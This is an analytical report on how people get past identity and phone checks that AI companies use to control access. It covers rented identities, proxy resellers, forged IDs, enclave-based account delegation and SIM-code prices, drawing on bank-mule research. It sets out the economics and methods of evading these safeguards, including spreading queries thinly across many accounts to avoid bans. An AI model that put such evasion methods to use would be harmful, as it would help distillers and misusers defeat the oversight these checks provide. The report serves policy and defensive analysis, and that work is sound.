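# Rented Identities and Proxy Accounts: What Evasion of Identity Checks Elsewhere Predicts for AI Access Controls

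## Identity checks on AI models and the ways another person's identity gets past them

Identity verification means checking that a person or organisation is who they claim to be, usually with a government document, a live selfie or a business registration. Banks made it routine, and *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) traces know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which are legal or voluntary duties to verify customers' identity before serving them, back to the banking sector. The paper proposes such checks for companies that sell computing power for AI. People now face similar checks when they join a crypto exchange, get a SIM card or, in many countries, sign up to deliver food through an app.

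In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, began asking some customers for identity documents, sometimes as a condition of using particular models or features. Anthropic's help page *Identity verification on Claude* opens with the company's reason: "Being responsible with powerful technology starts with knowing who is using it."

In banking, crypto, telecoms and delivery work, people get past identity checks through identity rental, in which a real, verified person knowingly lets someone else use their identity or account for pay. The lender is the person who passed the check, the renter is the person who uses the account, and a broker often matches them. The best-known example is the mule account, which one person opens or holds and another uses, usually to move money. How much identity rental will weaken identity-based controls on AI depends first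 on what those controls test.

### What a check establishes

*Identity Proofing Requirements*, a guideline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides identity checks into resolution, validation and verification. Resolution narrows a set of details down to one person. Validation tests whether the documents are genuine and accurate. Verification ties the applicant to the documents, typically by comparing the photograph with a live face. A liveness check protects this step by testing that a live person, and not a photo or recording, is in front of the camera. If the applicant passes, the company has established that the person named on the documents was in front of a camera at a particular time.

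The company then gives that person a password or an API key, which is a string of characters that software sends with each request to show which account the request belongs to. This weakens the protection, because the check tested a face but the account now opens with text that the person can give to anyone. The account lacks non-transferability, the property of a credential that its owner cannot, or would not want to, let another person use it. Passwords have almost none of this property, although faces have a good deal of it.

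One remedy is re-verification, which repeats the identity check during use to test whether the verified person is still using the account. NIST requires identity services to have a policy on when they will verify a user again. Its three examples are account recovery, account abandonment and a regulator's demand for recertification, and they do not include a suspicion that someone else is using the account. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI mentions a timetable for repeat checks on its help pages, although Anthropic's "routine platform integrity checks" could include them.

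An identity check also does not reveal what anyone will do with the account. OpenAI asks organisations for accurate information about their intended use, but applicants state this themselves, and a passport cannot confirm it.

### The checks now in use

Identity checks at AI companies differ mainly in what an evader needs, which may be a phone number, a payment card, another person or a registered organisation.

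Phone numbers are the cheapest identity check. According to Anthropic's *Verify your phone number*, everyone who opens a Claude account must enter a six-digit code that the company sends by text message. The number must come from a place where Anthropic offers its service, and it can serve at most three accounts. Anthropic does not accept landlines or internet-based numbers. According to OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?*, most people need no phone number for ChatGPT, but the company may ask for one from users of Codex, its coding agent, and requires one from developers creating their first API key. OpenAI also limits each number to three accounts, according to its *How many times can I use the same phone number*.

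A verification code sent to a phone number confirms that the applicant has access to the number, but not whose number it is. A SIM farm, a bank of many SIM cards used to receive verification codes or send bulk messages, can supply numbers in large quantities. At three accounts per number, 20,000 accounts require about 6,700 numbers, which is an inconvenience but not a serious obstacle.

A payment card is slightly better evidence of identity, but only indirectly. The bank that issued the card verified somebody, while the AI company sees only that the payment went through. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI accepts a bank card as identification. Qian, a researcher who has described the Chinese resale trade in Claude access, found that some accounts enter the trade through stolen card details, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90 percent off*. Cards are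 more useful later, for linking accounts to one another. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) lists shared payment methods among the signs of coordination in a group of accounts that the company attributed to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek.

An evader needs another person to pass a check of both government ID and face. Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026) reported that Anthropic began asking some Claude users for both in April 2026. The user must have a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card in hand. Anthropic refuses photocopies, scans, screenshots and digital IDs, and may also ask for a live selfie. An outside firm, Persona, collects and holds the images.

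It is not entirely clear who has to go through Anthropic's ID check. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a company spokesperson, Michael Aciman, described the check as a way to appeal for a small subset of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned. Anthropic's help page lists broader uses, including access to "certain capabilities" and routine checks. If the spokesperson's description is more accurate, Anthropic mostly checks ID when it already suspects an account, and an account that looks ordinary may never be checked.

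OpenAI also tells account holders, in *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*, that it occasionally asks for a government ID. Its more visible check on ChatGPT users is for age. Huxiu's *OpenAI与Anthropic要求用户验证身份，AI匿名时代终结* (2026), an article on a Chinese business and technology site, describes a model that OpenAI introduced in January 2026 to predict from behaviour whether a user is a minor. An adult whom the model misjudges can correct the error with an ID and a live selfie, and OpenAI then learns only that the user is an adult, not who they are.

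The most demanding check is organisation verification, which OpenAI launched in April 2025 for developers who wanted its advanced models. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reported that each government ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days, and Huxiu still reported that rule in June 2026. The current version of OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, from mid-November 2026, states that individuals "can verify only one account or organization", does not mention the 90-day period, and says that anyone who attempts several verifications risks being blocked. Someone lending their passport could verify about four organisations a year under the older rule. Read literally, the newer rule allows only one, so a broker who wants ten verified accounts has to find ten people.

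Huxiu was too optimistic when it claimed that the 90-day limit had completely closed off the business of hoarding accounts for resale. Five months later, *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Dagher, Xiao and Feldman, 2026) described about six tenants of a Beijing office building who spend their days reselling access to Claude and ChatGPT through accounts registered abroad. Limiting the number of accounts per person makes each account scarcer, and presumably more expensive, but it doesn't stop people from lending the one they have.

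Besides a person's ID, OpenAI may ask for the organisation's legal name, address, tax or registration number and official documents, along with evidence that the applicant has authority to act for it. OpenAI may compare these with official business or tax records and screen for risk. Anthropic had added a similar business check to its help page by the end of August 2026. Applicants who fail OpenAI's check keep whatever access they already had, so the check protects only the products that require it. Passing may not be enough to get access, because some products also require a separate review or a place on a list of approved users. For restricted cybersecurity capabilities, OpenAI uses a trusted access programme, which gives vetted users AI capabilities that the company blocks for everyone else.

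### Five ways past a check

An evader can defeat these checks with a false identity, with a real one, or by never facing a check at all.

| Way past | Who faces the check | Document and face | What the verified person knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged identity | The evader, with a false document or a computer-generated face | At least one is false | There may be no such person |
| Stolen identity | The evader posing as the victim, or a victim acting under false pretences | Document real, face real or faked | Nothing, or a false story |
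| Rented identity | The lender | Both real | That someone else will use the account |
| Proxy service | Whoever supplied the service with its accounts | Often both real | Varies |
| Authorised insider | The insider, or a colleague on behalf of the organisation | Both real | The insider knows; the organisation may not |

Document checks are built to stop forgery, which AI has made easier. Qian, in ChinaTalk's *How to buy cheap Claude tokens*, describes AI services that produce fake IDs good enough to pass verification on major platforms, and deepfake tools that defeat remote face checks. Verifiers can compare the details with the issuing authority's records, inspect the document's security features and look for signs that someone has fed a false video into the camera stream. Neither forgers nor verifiers have won for good, but better technology can help verifiers because a forgery contains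 something false to detect.

When someone uses a stolen identity, the document is real, and the victim has every reason to complain. The same is true of stolen accounts and keys, where the thief takes over access after the rightful owner has passed any checks. Even then, the misuse can take time to discover. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole API keys from businesses they had broken into, then used one of the keys for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. A lender who has been paid for the use of an account, by contrast, will not report its misuse, at least while the payments continue.

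Qian reports that identity rental has already reached AI accounts. Where a platform can detect computer-generated faces, Qian writes, agents travel to lower-income countries in Africa or Latin America and recruit real people willing to complete the check. This is one researcher's description of a hidden trade, with no count of how many people have done it. The sequence is still plausible, and it matters here because better forgery detection gives evaders a reason to recruit real people.

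It can be hard to tell a rented identity from a stolen one. Someone paid to hold up their passport and turn their head may not know what account they are opening or for whom. The company sees the same passport and face whether or not they know, but the threat of a penalty can deter only people who understand what they are doing.

A proxy service is a business that holds verified accounts and passes its customers' requests through them, so that the AI company sees only the proxy. (Chinese developers call a proxy service that resells foreign AI models a "transfer station.") The service must obtain forged, stolen or rented accounts and replace those that the AI company bans. Its customers don't have to pass the AI company's identity check. One person's selfie can verify an account used by dozens of strangers, who need not know that anyone lent an identity.

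An authorised insider is someone who has legitimate access, usually through an employer, and shares it with a person who has none. Organisation checks are the most exposed to this because one representative shows an ID on behalf of a company, and many colleagues may then work under its account. OpenAI's approved-user lists limit who may use some products, but a listed user can still enter a question for someone who is not on the list. NIST warns of collusion by the verifier's own staff, who might approve an applicant they should reject. Controls on those staff do not stop an insider at the customer from sharing access.

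Rented identities, proxy services stocked with them, and insiders are all hard to catch at sign-up because the document is genuine, the face matches it, and the person is alive and present. NIST's *Threats and Security Considerations* lists seven threats to enrolment: automated sign-ups, falsified evidence, synthetic identities, stolen identities, social engineering, false claims about a real identity, and fake video. A willing, paid lender is not on the list. The nearest entry is social engineering, where an attacker tricks someone into completing the check, for example by posing as an employer. NIST recommends training staff to notice coercion or distress, and sending notice of the check to the applicant's confirmed address. These measures do little against a willing lender, who shows no distress and expects the notice.

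Some of NIST's other recommendations are more promising because they involve checking more than the applicant. A device fingerprint, an identifier that a service derives from a machine's hardware and software, can reveal that one computer was used for many enrolments. Velocity checks detect bursts of activity that no ordinary customer would produce. Both depend on the evader doing something many times, so there is very little for them to detect when one person lends an identity to one renter.

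### Three kinds of evader

How much evasion of identity checks on AI matters depends on who evades them. The people who do so fall into different groups, though much of the public argument about these checks treats all evaders as one group.

Among people who use someone else's identity to pass a check, the most sympathetic are ordinary users excluded because of where they live or what papers they hold. Anthropic accepts only users who are physically in a supported location, and it turns away people whose only ID is digital or a temporary paper one. Others may be excluded for reasons nobody has explained to them. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) relays complaints, first gathered by the news outlet Meduza, from holders of Russian passports who lost their Claude accounts after an ID check. One was a paying subscriber living in New Zealand, a supported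 country, on a four-year visa. Others were in Georgia and Armenia. These reports come from the users themselves, and nobody has established that nationality was the cause. Anthropic's published rules do not mention Russian citizenship. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* listed "account creation from an unsupported location" among the grounds for a ban after verification. The later text omits that line, and that ground would not obviously explain why the subscriber in New Zealand lost access.

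An excluded programmer who borrows a cousin's account does little harm. But together, such people may give proxy services steady business, and their traffic helps hide more harmful customers. Anthropic found one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed unrelated customers' requests with those of a far more damaging client.

That client was a bulk user, someone who needs an enormous number of answers. The main example is distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another. Distillation is normal when a company uses it on its own models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic later told US lawmakers, according to Lawfare, that operators affiliated with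 Alibaba had used more than 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic competes with all four companies, and the attributions are its own, though it says industry partners corroborated some of the February ones.

In the Alibaba case, 28.8 million exchanges spread evenly over 25,000 accounts and 45 days come to about 26 per account per day, which a busy programmer could exceed in a morning. The traffic was surely less even than that, but an operator with enough accounts can keep each of them looking unremarkable. Anthropic caught the February campaigns because the accounts behaved alike, with synchronised timing, near-identical prompts, and shared payment methods and network addresses. An ID check would instead raise a bulk user's costs, since each additional account would require another person willing to show their face.

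Unlike a distiller, the rare user who wants one dangerous answer, such as a missing step in making a weapon, needs only one account, perhaps for an afternoon. Suppose, for illustration, that a rented identity costs $50 and every account requires one. A distiller using 25,000 accounts would pay $1.25 million, which might change a company's plans, while the rare user would pay $50. A velocity check would have no repeated activity to detect, and there would be no second account to compare with the first.

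There is little evidence about people who borrow a verified account to ask a single question, partly because one question leaves few traces. The misuse cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report ranged from espionage and fraud to biological misuse and weapons development, and the company chose them because they were notable. Those in the section on cyber operations were mostly sustained campaigns, which give investigators something to follow. Apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse in the report involved Claude Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's most capable classes of model. Anthropic credits its safeguards for the absence of malicious cyber activity on those models, and it may well be right, but a person who borrowed a verified account, asked one question and left would also be absent from such a report.

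## Theory: when a verified account will be lent, and what could stop it

Whether someone will rent out a verified identity at a given price depends mostly on what they could lose. A small model with a lender, a renter and a broker can show which controls raise the price of an account and which kinds of evader the higher price would affect.

### The lending condition

Lending an account exposes the lender to two costs. The company, a bank or the police may trace misuse back to the lender, who then faces a penalty such as a fine, a criminal record or a demand for repayment. The lender may also lose their own access, since a company that bans an account can refuse the same face and passport next time. Someone who weighs these costs will accept if

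rent > (chance of detection × penalty) + value of the access lost.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lender faces a 2% chance of a $1,000 penalty, an expected cost of $20, and values the access they would lose at $10. They will lend for anything above $30. If a broker spends another $20 finding the lender and handing over the account, a renter will have to pay at least $50.

The renter will pay up to the value of the access, or less if something cheaper would do, such as a forged document or a model that anyone can download. A market exists when

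value of the access to the renter > (chance of detection × penalty) + value of the access lost + broker's costs.

A renter who values the access at $200 can therefore make a deal at some price between $50 and $200. If many people are willing to lend, competition should push the price towards $50. A low price in a survey or test purchase is then a sign that lenders have little to fear, but it is almost no guide to how much renters would pay if they had to.

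A government could price out a renter who values access at $200 by raising the penalty for lending above $8,500, or the chance of detection above 17%. If the renter values access at $50,000 and the chance of detection is still 2%, the penalty would have to reach about $2.5 million. Few lenders could pay that, so the threat of it would probably deter them no more than the threat of bankruptcy.

The lending condition depends on what the lender believes, so a person who does not know they are lending anything puts the chance of a penalty at zero. People also differ a great deal in what they would lose by lending. Because OpenAI allows only one verification per person, a programmer who will want verified access later has a lot to lose. Someone who has never heard of an API key loses nothing, so a sensible broker would look for people like that.

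The average person's reluctance to lend therefore doesn't help much in predicting whether renters can get accounts. A renter who needs one account needs only the cheapest lender a broker can reach anywhere in the world, but one who needs 10,000 must keep recruiting after the most willing lenders have run out, so the price of each further account should rise.

### What evasion costs

An evader's bill depends on how many accounts the job takes. If an account survives a certain amount of use before the company bans it, then

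accounts needed = use required ÷ use per account before a ban, rounded up to a whole number and never less than one.

Not every account works. The seller may have invented it, or the company may close it before the renter logs in. If four accounts in five work, the evader must buy 1.25 on average to get one that does, so dividing by the chance that an account works gives the full expected cost:

total cost = accounts needed × price per account ÷ chance that an account works.

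The table shows this for two evaders, again with invented numbers. One is a bulk user who needs 10 million queries, and the other needs a single session of 20. In every row, 80% of accounts work.

| Situation | Price per account | Queries before a ban | Cost to the bulk user | Cost of one session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $50 | 1,000 | $625,000 | $62.50 |
| Price rises fourfold | $200 | 1,000 | $2.5 million | $250 |
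| Bans come ten times sooner | $50 | 100 | $6.25 million | $62.50 |
| Both changes | $200 | 100 | $25 million | $250 |
| Bans come after 10 queries | $50 | 10 | $62.5 million | $125 |

A higher price multiplies both evaders' bills by the same factor, but the bulk user pays nearly $1.9 million more and the one-session user pays $187.50 more. Whether either gives up depends on what the access is worth to them. Before the increase, the one-session user already pays about $3 per query, 50 times the bulk user's rate, and presumably accepts that.

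Faster bans create a much larger difference between the bulk user's costs and the one-session user's. They multiply the bulk user's costs but don't raise the one-session user's unless the company can ban an account during the session. Even a ban after ten queries only forces the one-session user to buy a second account.

The formula treats accounts as independent, which makes bulk evasion look easier than it is. When a company can link accounts and close them as a batch, any given account is less likely to work, regardless of how the evader used it. But the number of queries before a ban is partly the evader's choice, because an evader can use each account more gently. A patient evader can therefore spend less money on accounts.

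The formula also omits two factors that affect the one-session user, one that deters them and one that helps them. The first is the effort of finding a broker, which takes time and carries the risk of approaching a swindler or an undercover officer. A bulk user can spread that effort over thousands of accounts, but a first-time buyer bears all of it for one session, and it may well be the largest real deterrent they face. The second is proxy services, which make the search easier and remove the minimum of one account. A customer who sends 20 queries through an account that dozens of others are using pays for a small fraction of it.

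### Cheating, escrow and trusted hardware

In the model so far, both sides keep their word. In practice, each can gain by cheating, and neither can take the other to court. A lender can take the rent and then reset the password, or rent the same account to several people. A renter can refuse to pay, resell the access, or use the account for something much worse than the lender agreed to.

Distrust can close a market that would otherwise exist. If the renter who values access at $200 sees an even chance that the lender will take the account back before it is of any use, they will offer at most $100. The lender may suspect that the renter is planning a fraud and put the chance of detection at 20% instead of 2%. The expected penalty then rises to $200, and the lowest price the lender will accept rises from $50 to $230, which is more than the renter will offer.

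*DelegaTEE* (Matetic, Schneider and colleagues, 2018) observed that people who want to lend access usually have to hand over the password, which gives the other person the entire account. It concluded that this kind of lending is mostly limited to "closed circles with high levels of mutual trust". Family members share streaming passwords this way. Strangers trading access across countries need a substitute for that trust.

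The oldest solution is escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until the buyer receives the goods. In the cost formula, escrow raises the chance that a paid-for account works. If the bulk user at the starting point paid only for working accounts, the bill would fall from $625,000 to $500,000. But escrow depends on someone who can settle disputes. Matetic and colleagues discuss sites where strangers swap cryptocurrency for bank transfers, and the site holds the cryptocurrency until the seller confirms payment. In a dispute, the site can ask for screenshots, which are easy to forge, or contact the bank, which may make the bank suspicious of its customer. An escrow agent for rented accounts would have the same difficulty, and could do little about a renter who misuses the account a month after the agent releases the money.

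*DelegaTEE* offers a technical alternative that relies on a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which is a sealed-off part of a processor. Even the computer's owner cannot inspect or alter the program running in the enclave, and the enclave can send a remote party cryptographic evidence of which program it is running. The lender gives the enclave the password and a set of rules, such as how long the access lasts or how much the renter may spend. The renter's requests go through the enclave, which logs in, enforces the rules and records what each side did, without revealing the password to the renter. The traffic is meant to look to the service like the lender's own.

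Matetic and colleagues built this for email, PayPal, bank cards and general website access. The enclave can run on the renter's own machine or on a broker's. Fetching an inbox took 1.12 seconds directly, 1.19 seconds through an enclave, and 1.45 seconds through the broker's version. Consumer-grade computers could serve around 100 people at once. Speed and hardware are therefore not much of an obstacle.

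In computer security terms, the system turns mandatory access control, where the service decides who may use something, into discretionary access control, where the account holder decides. The paper describes good uses for this, such as letting an assistant answer some of one's email, but also predicts resale markets that would compete with the services themselves and often break their terms of use. In the model, the lender's rules limit what the renter can do, so the chance of a penalty falls back towards 2%, and a deal with the $200 renter becomes possible again.

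Several obstacles to lending an account remain. According to the paper, the enclave can handle email codes and authentication apps, but not challenges sent to the lender's phone. A payment company may also notice that an American's account has suddenly become active in Nigeria and ask the account holder to confirm the transaction. Many services do not allow two sessions at once, and each new service requires its own software module. The paper offers partial solutions to some of these problems and leaves open whether services can defend themselves against unwanted delegation.

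An enclave can hold only data, such as passwords and API keys, not a living face. Repeating the face check at unpredictable times would therefore require the lender to be available throughout the rental. Some lenders would agree to this for more rent, but the broker would have to stay in contact with them after recruiting them.

*DelegaTEE* protects the lender better than the renter, because the lender still knows the password and can change it. *Liquefaction* (Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) addresses this gap for cryptocurrency wallets. A wallet opens with a private key, a secret number that is supposed to be under one person's control. In *Liquefaction*, the enclave holds the key, and even the wallet's owner can use it only under agreed rules. The paper calls this encumbering the key. The owner can then rent out the wallet but cannot cheat the renter, and the enclave can exchange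 payment and access at the same time, so neither side has to go first. Even tokens designed to be non-transferable can be rented this way, because the token stays in the wallet and only control of the wallet changes hands. Running costs are low, but the scheme is only as secure as the hardware, and researchers have repeatedly found flaws in trusted hardware.

*Complete Knowledge*, by Kelkar, Babel and colleagues, develops a countermeasure, which Austgen and colleagues also discuss. An ordinary cryptographic proof can show that someone can sign with a key, but a person can produce the same proof with the help of an enclave that permits only certain signatures. A proof of complete knowledge shows that the person can use the key for anything. One version uses an enclave program that reveals the key to its user. The other uses the specialised chips that mine cryptocurrency. These chips accept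 only unencrypted input, so anyone who completes the proof has had the chance to read the key.

Making sure that lenders know their own secrets is meant to discourage lending by keeping them able to cheat the renter. Kelkar and colleagues give the example of a voter who sells a vote. If the voter is known to have the full key, the buyer cannot rely on any promise about how the voter will use it. The same should hold for a rented account. A lender with the key can still share it, but the renter cannot be sure of keeping access. A company that lets people recover an account with their face and passport already lets every lender take the account back, without any cryptography.

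### Making a credential costly to lend

Cryptographers worked on the problem of lending long before enclaves were common, because they wanted to build anonymous credentials. An anonymous credential lets someone prove a fact, such as holding a subscription, without revealing who they are. Because the service cannot identify its users, it cannot easily notice when several people share one subscription.

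An early way to deter lending was to tie each credential to a valuable secret from outside the system, such as the key to the user's bank account, so that anyone who lent the credential would also hand over the account. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya, in *An Efficient System for Non-transferable Anonymous Credentials with Optional Anonymity Revocation* (2001), pointed out that such a key does not always exist, and proposed all-or-nothing sharing instead. The system encrypts a user's secret keys under one another, in a loop, so that anyone who obtains one of them can unlock the rest. A person who lends a friend a library pass also gives the friend every other credential they hold in the system. The two methods can be combined.

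Both methods raise the value of the access the lender would lose. In the invented example, the lender valued that access at $10. If the lender also expected to lose $5,000 worth of other accounts by lending, the lowest possible price would rise from $50 to $5,050. Nearly all casual renters would drop out, but the renter who valued access at $50,000 would not.

The technique required a lot of computation by the standards of 2001. Proving possession of a credential in the basic system took about 22 exponentiations, the slow step in this kind of cryptography, and establishing a new pseudonym under all-or-nothing sharing took about 200. That is a negligible amount of work for a modern phone, and the remaining problems are about people and institutions.

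The deterrent works only on people who have something to lose. Lysyanskaya and three co-authors faced this problem in an earlier paper on pseudonym systems, where each user's credentials depended on a master key. They relied on a certification authority to connect pseudonyms to real people with a stake in keeping that key secret. They noted that a dishonest authority could admit users with "nothing to lose in the outside world". A broker doesn't need a dishonest authority, because he can recruit real people with little to lose online. All-or-nothing sharing would deter a well-off professional most and a poor person with no bank account least, though the poor person was more likely to lend in the first place.

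All-or-nothing sharing also assumes that a renter must learn the secret behind a credential to use it, which is no longer a safe assumption. A lender can keep every key and carry out the renter's requests personally, as an insider might for a friend. An enclave can automate this by holding all the lender's credentials and letting the renter use only one. The lender still risks a ban and a penalty, but no longer risks the other accounts. Any system that lets someone use a secret without learning it will weaken the deterrent, including *DelegaTEE*, which was not designed to defeat all-or-nothing sharing.

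An AI company could not introduce all-or-nothing sharing alone. Its own account is usually worth too little for the threat of losing it to deter lending, so banks or governments would have to let their credentials be part of the bundle. An honest user who lost one secret to a thief would then lose everything, and it is hard to see why a government would impose that risk to protect access to a chatbot.

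*Personhood credentials* (2024) proposes a scarce credential that people could use to prove they are real people without revealing who they are. A state could, for example, issue one to each holder of a tax number. The paper argues that phone numbers, email addresses and hardware authenticators are not scarce enough to show that account holders are distinct people. It also notes that photographs of people holding up their passports are for sale, and that charging for accounts burdens poorer users without stopping the most profitable abuse.

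Scarcity and non-transferability affect different parts of the model. Like OpenAI's limit on verifications, a rule of one credential per person makes a bulk user run out of willing lenders sooner, but it doesn't make anyone less willing to lend. The paper expects issuers to take steps to keep credentials from bad actors, which scarcity alone would not do.

### Mules as the scarce input in bank fraud

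The best theoretical case that identity controls work comes from bank fraud, where criminals seem to have had far more stolen passwords than people willing to move the money. Florêncio and Herley's *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (2011) starts from Regulation E, a US Federal Reserve rule that limits a customer's liability for an unauthorised electronic transfer to $50. Most banks refund the full amount.

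A bank that promises refunds cannot also allow transfers that are both irreversible and easy for the customer to deny making. Otherwise any customer could send money to a second account under their own control, claim fraud and collect the refund. Florêncio and Herley infer that the bank must be able to reverse any transfer that requires only a password. A thief with a stolen password can therefore move the money but cannot be sure of keeping it.

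Identity checks make it harder for thieves to open bank accounts under false names. US banks required a government ID, a Social Security number and a visit to a branch, usually in front of a camera. Faking all this is costly, and banks quickly freeze accounts that receive stolen money. So thieves use people who already have accounts, known as mules. The mule receives the stolen funds by a reversible transfer and sends them on by an irreversible one, such as a wire service that pays out cash.

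In the paper's example, a thief moves $9,000 from a victim's account to a mule, who keeps $900 as commission and forwards $8,100. When the victim reports the fraud, the bank refunds the victim and takes $9,000 back from the mule's account. The victim ends up with no loss, the thief has $8,100, and the mule is $8,100 in debt. The thief has in effect robbed the mule, or the bank if the mule cannot pay. The draft's abstract used the word "demonstrate" for this conclusion, but the abstract of the journal version, *Is Everything We Know About Password Stealing Wrong?* (November 2012), uses the more cautious "suggests".

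If every theft uses up a mule, the number of thefts depends on recruitment. Florêncio and Herley cite researchers who watched one network of infected computers for ten days and found 8,310 stolen banking passwords, or about 303,000 a year. The journalist Brian Krebs interviewed more than 150 mules and reported that most handled one transfer. At one transfer per mule, this network would have needed about 303,000 mules a year to use every password. Florêncio and Herley also quote a Cisco report that stolen credentials might outnumber mule capacity by as much as 10,000 to 1. A year earlier, in *Phishing and Money Mules*, Florêncio and Herley (2010) had already called recruitment, rather than password theft, the apparent "true bottleneck in online fraud".

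Prices support the same conclusion. Sellers on underground markets offered bank credentials for at most about 5% of the balance they unlocked. Thieves would hardly give up 95% of the money if they could collect it themselves, so the difficult step must come after getting the password. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, according to the paper, nobody had observed a sale, only offers. An asking price can still serve as an upper limit on what genuine credentials fetch, but it means little if the seller has no credentials and is trying to cheat the buyer.

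The bottleneck argument fits the cost formula closely. As with the bulk user's queries, the more an account can be used before it is banned, the fewer accounts are needed. Florêncio and Herley calculate that a thief who can clear five transfers through an account before the bank freezes it needs one fifth as many accounts as stolen credentials. For the network above, that would be about 61,000 mules a year instead of 303,000.

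The lending condition helps explain why mules were so hard to find. A mule who understood the arrangement would refuse a $900 commission if the chance of losing $9,000 were above 10%. If victims notice nearly all large transfers, as Florêncio and Herley assume, the true chance must have been much higher. A larger commission would not have solved the problem. Because the bank recovers the whole sum from the mule, an informed mule who was nearly certain to face a reversal would want almost the full $9,000, which would leave the thief almost nothing. Thieves therefore had to find people they could fool, often with a story about a job as a "clearing agent", or people with so little money that the bank could not collect.

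This is an impressive result for identity controls, but it depends on more than the identity check. Victims complained quickly, and banks could reverse the transfer. The bank's recovery also made the lender's penalty grow with the thief's gain, which is unusual and very useful. Lending access to an information service has none of these features by default. There may be no victim to complain, the company cannot take back an answer once the renter has read it, and the lender's penalty does not depend on what the answer was worth.

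Florêncio and Herley studied US consumer bank accounts and did not claim that their conclusions apply elsewhere. Their thieves were also all bulk users, with many stolen passwords and too few mules to turn them into money. A ratio of 10,000 stolen passwords to each mule would defeat a criminal who had to use every password, but it would only raise the price for someone who needed a single mule.

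## Price surveys, test purchases and field experiments

Florêncio and Herley had to argue from asking prices because nobody had observed a sale of stolen bank passwords. The evidence on some other kinds of account is better. Researchers have recorded sellers' prices daily for a year, and others have bought thousands of accounts to see how many worked. Most of this evidence concerns phone numbers, the weakest check AI companies use, and there is less of it for accounts that require a passport and a face check.

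### A year of prices for text-message codes

The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI) tracks the price of getting past a text-message check. The sellers it tracks run SIM farms or hold large numbers of virtual phone numbers. A customer chooses a platform and a country, and the seller passes on the code that the platform sends to one of the seller's numbers, so the customer never handles the SIM card. Anton Dek, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues published their analysis of the index, *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, in *Science* in December 2025.

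The team began with 17 sellers and ranked them by web traffic. According to COTSI's *Methodology*, it then chose from the ten largest those whose prices and stock a script could collect freely. University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) says four sellers are used at any one time, with others in reserve, while the methodology page mentions five. The data behind the *Science* paper run from 25 July 2024 to 27 July 2025 and cover 197 countries and more than 500 platforms, including OpenAI.

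The index's averages weight each price by the number of codes sellers list at it. This suits a bulk user, who can't fill an order from a seller with three codes left. But the weights reflect listed stock rather than sales, so codes that nobody wants keep counting towards the average. An outsider also can't easily check that the stock exists.

The index probably understates prices because of the sellers it covers. COTSI describes the second-largest seller as more expensive, but the index leaves that seller out, partly because its data are behind a login. The index also appears to include one seller that the team suspects of supplying virtual numbers, which tend to be cheap and to fail more often.

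Even if the true prices are somewhat higher, they are still very low. A typical code costs around 50 cents. The yearly average was $0.08 for Russian numbers, $0.10 for British ones and $0.26 for American ones, against $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan. The University of Cambridge gives worldwide averages by platform of $0.08 for Meta, Grindr and Shopify, $0.10 for X and Instagram, $0.11 for TikTok and LinkedIn, and $0.12 for Amazon. The messaging apps WhatsApp and Telegram are much more expensive, at $1.02 and $0.89 respectively.

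These prices estimate the marginal cost of evasion, which is what an evader pays to get one more account past the check. Buying one code for each of the 20,000 Claude accounts in the proxy network that Anthropic found would cost about $2,000 in total at the average British price and $98,600 at the average Japanese price. The higher total might bother a small reseller, but a company trying to copy a frontier model would hardly notice it. An evader also has no reason to pay the Japanese price if the AI company accepts British phone numbers, so the cost of evading a phone check depends on the cheapest country whose numbers the service accepts.

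### Do SIM prices and ID rules explain the differences?

The Cambridge team attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and strict rules about who can buy one. If that is right, governments could make fake accounts more expensive by regulating SIM cards. Japan has both expensive cards and a requirement to prove residence, so the two effects can't be separated there. In Türkiye, SIM cards are cheap, but registration is complicated and ties the number to a passport, according to Malaysiakini's *'Verifying' fake accounts via SMS cheaper than your coffee* (2025). The article names Türkiye, alongside Japan, as a country whose codes are more expensive, so strict registration seems able to raise the price even where SIM cards are cheap.

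A requirement to show ID is not enough, though, as the countries with low prices demonstrate.

| Country | Average price of a code | ID required to register a SIM card |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | Yes, with proof of residence |
| Australia | $3.24 | Yes, photo ID |
| Malaysia | $0.40 (23 December 2025) | Yes |
| United States | $0.26 | No national rule |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | No |
| Russia | $0.08 | Yes |

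Malaysia requires proof of identity to register a SIM card, yet a Malaysian code costs less than the typical code worldwide. Russia also requires ID, and its codes were the cheapest in the table. Sellers withdrew Russian numbers by September 2025, after a new law against registering accounts for third parties. Indonesia requires registration too, and The Jerusalem Post reports that its numbers cost 10 cents or less.

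Part of the difference may come from how many cards one person can register. Malaysia was planning to limit its citizens to two prepaid cards per operator, but Malaysiakini points out that with 12 operators, one person could still hold 24. Since each card can generally verify one account on a given platform, one willing Malaysian could supply 24 accounts on every platform in the index without breaking the limit. Although the rule ties each number to a real person, a seller could still get many accounts from a few people.

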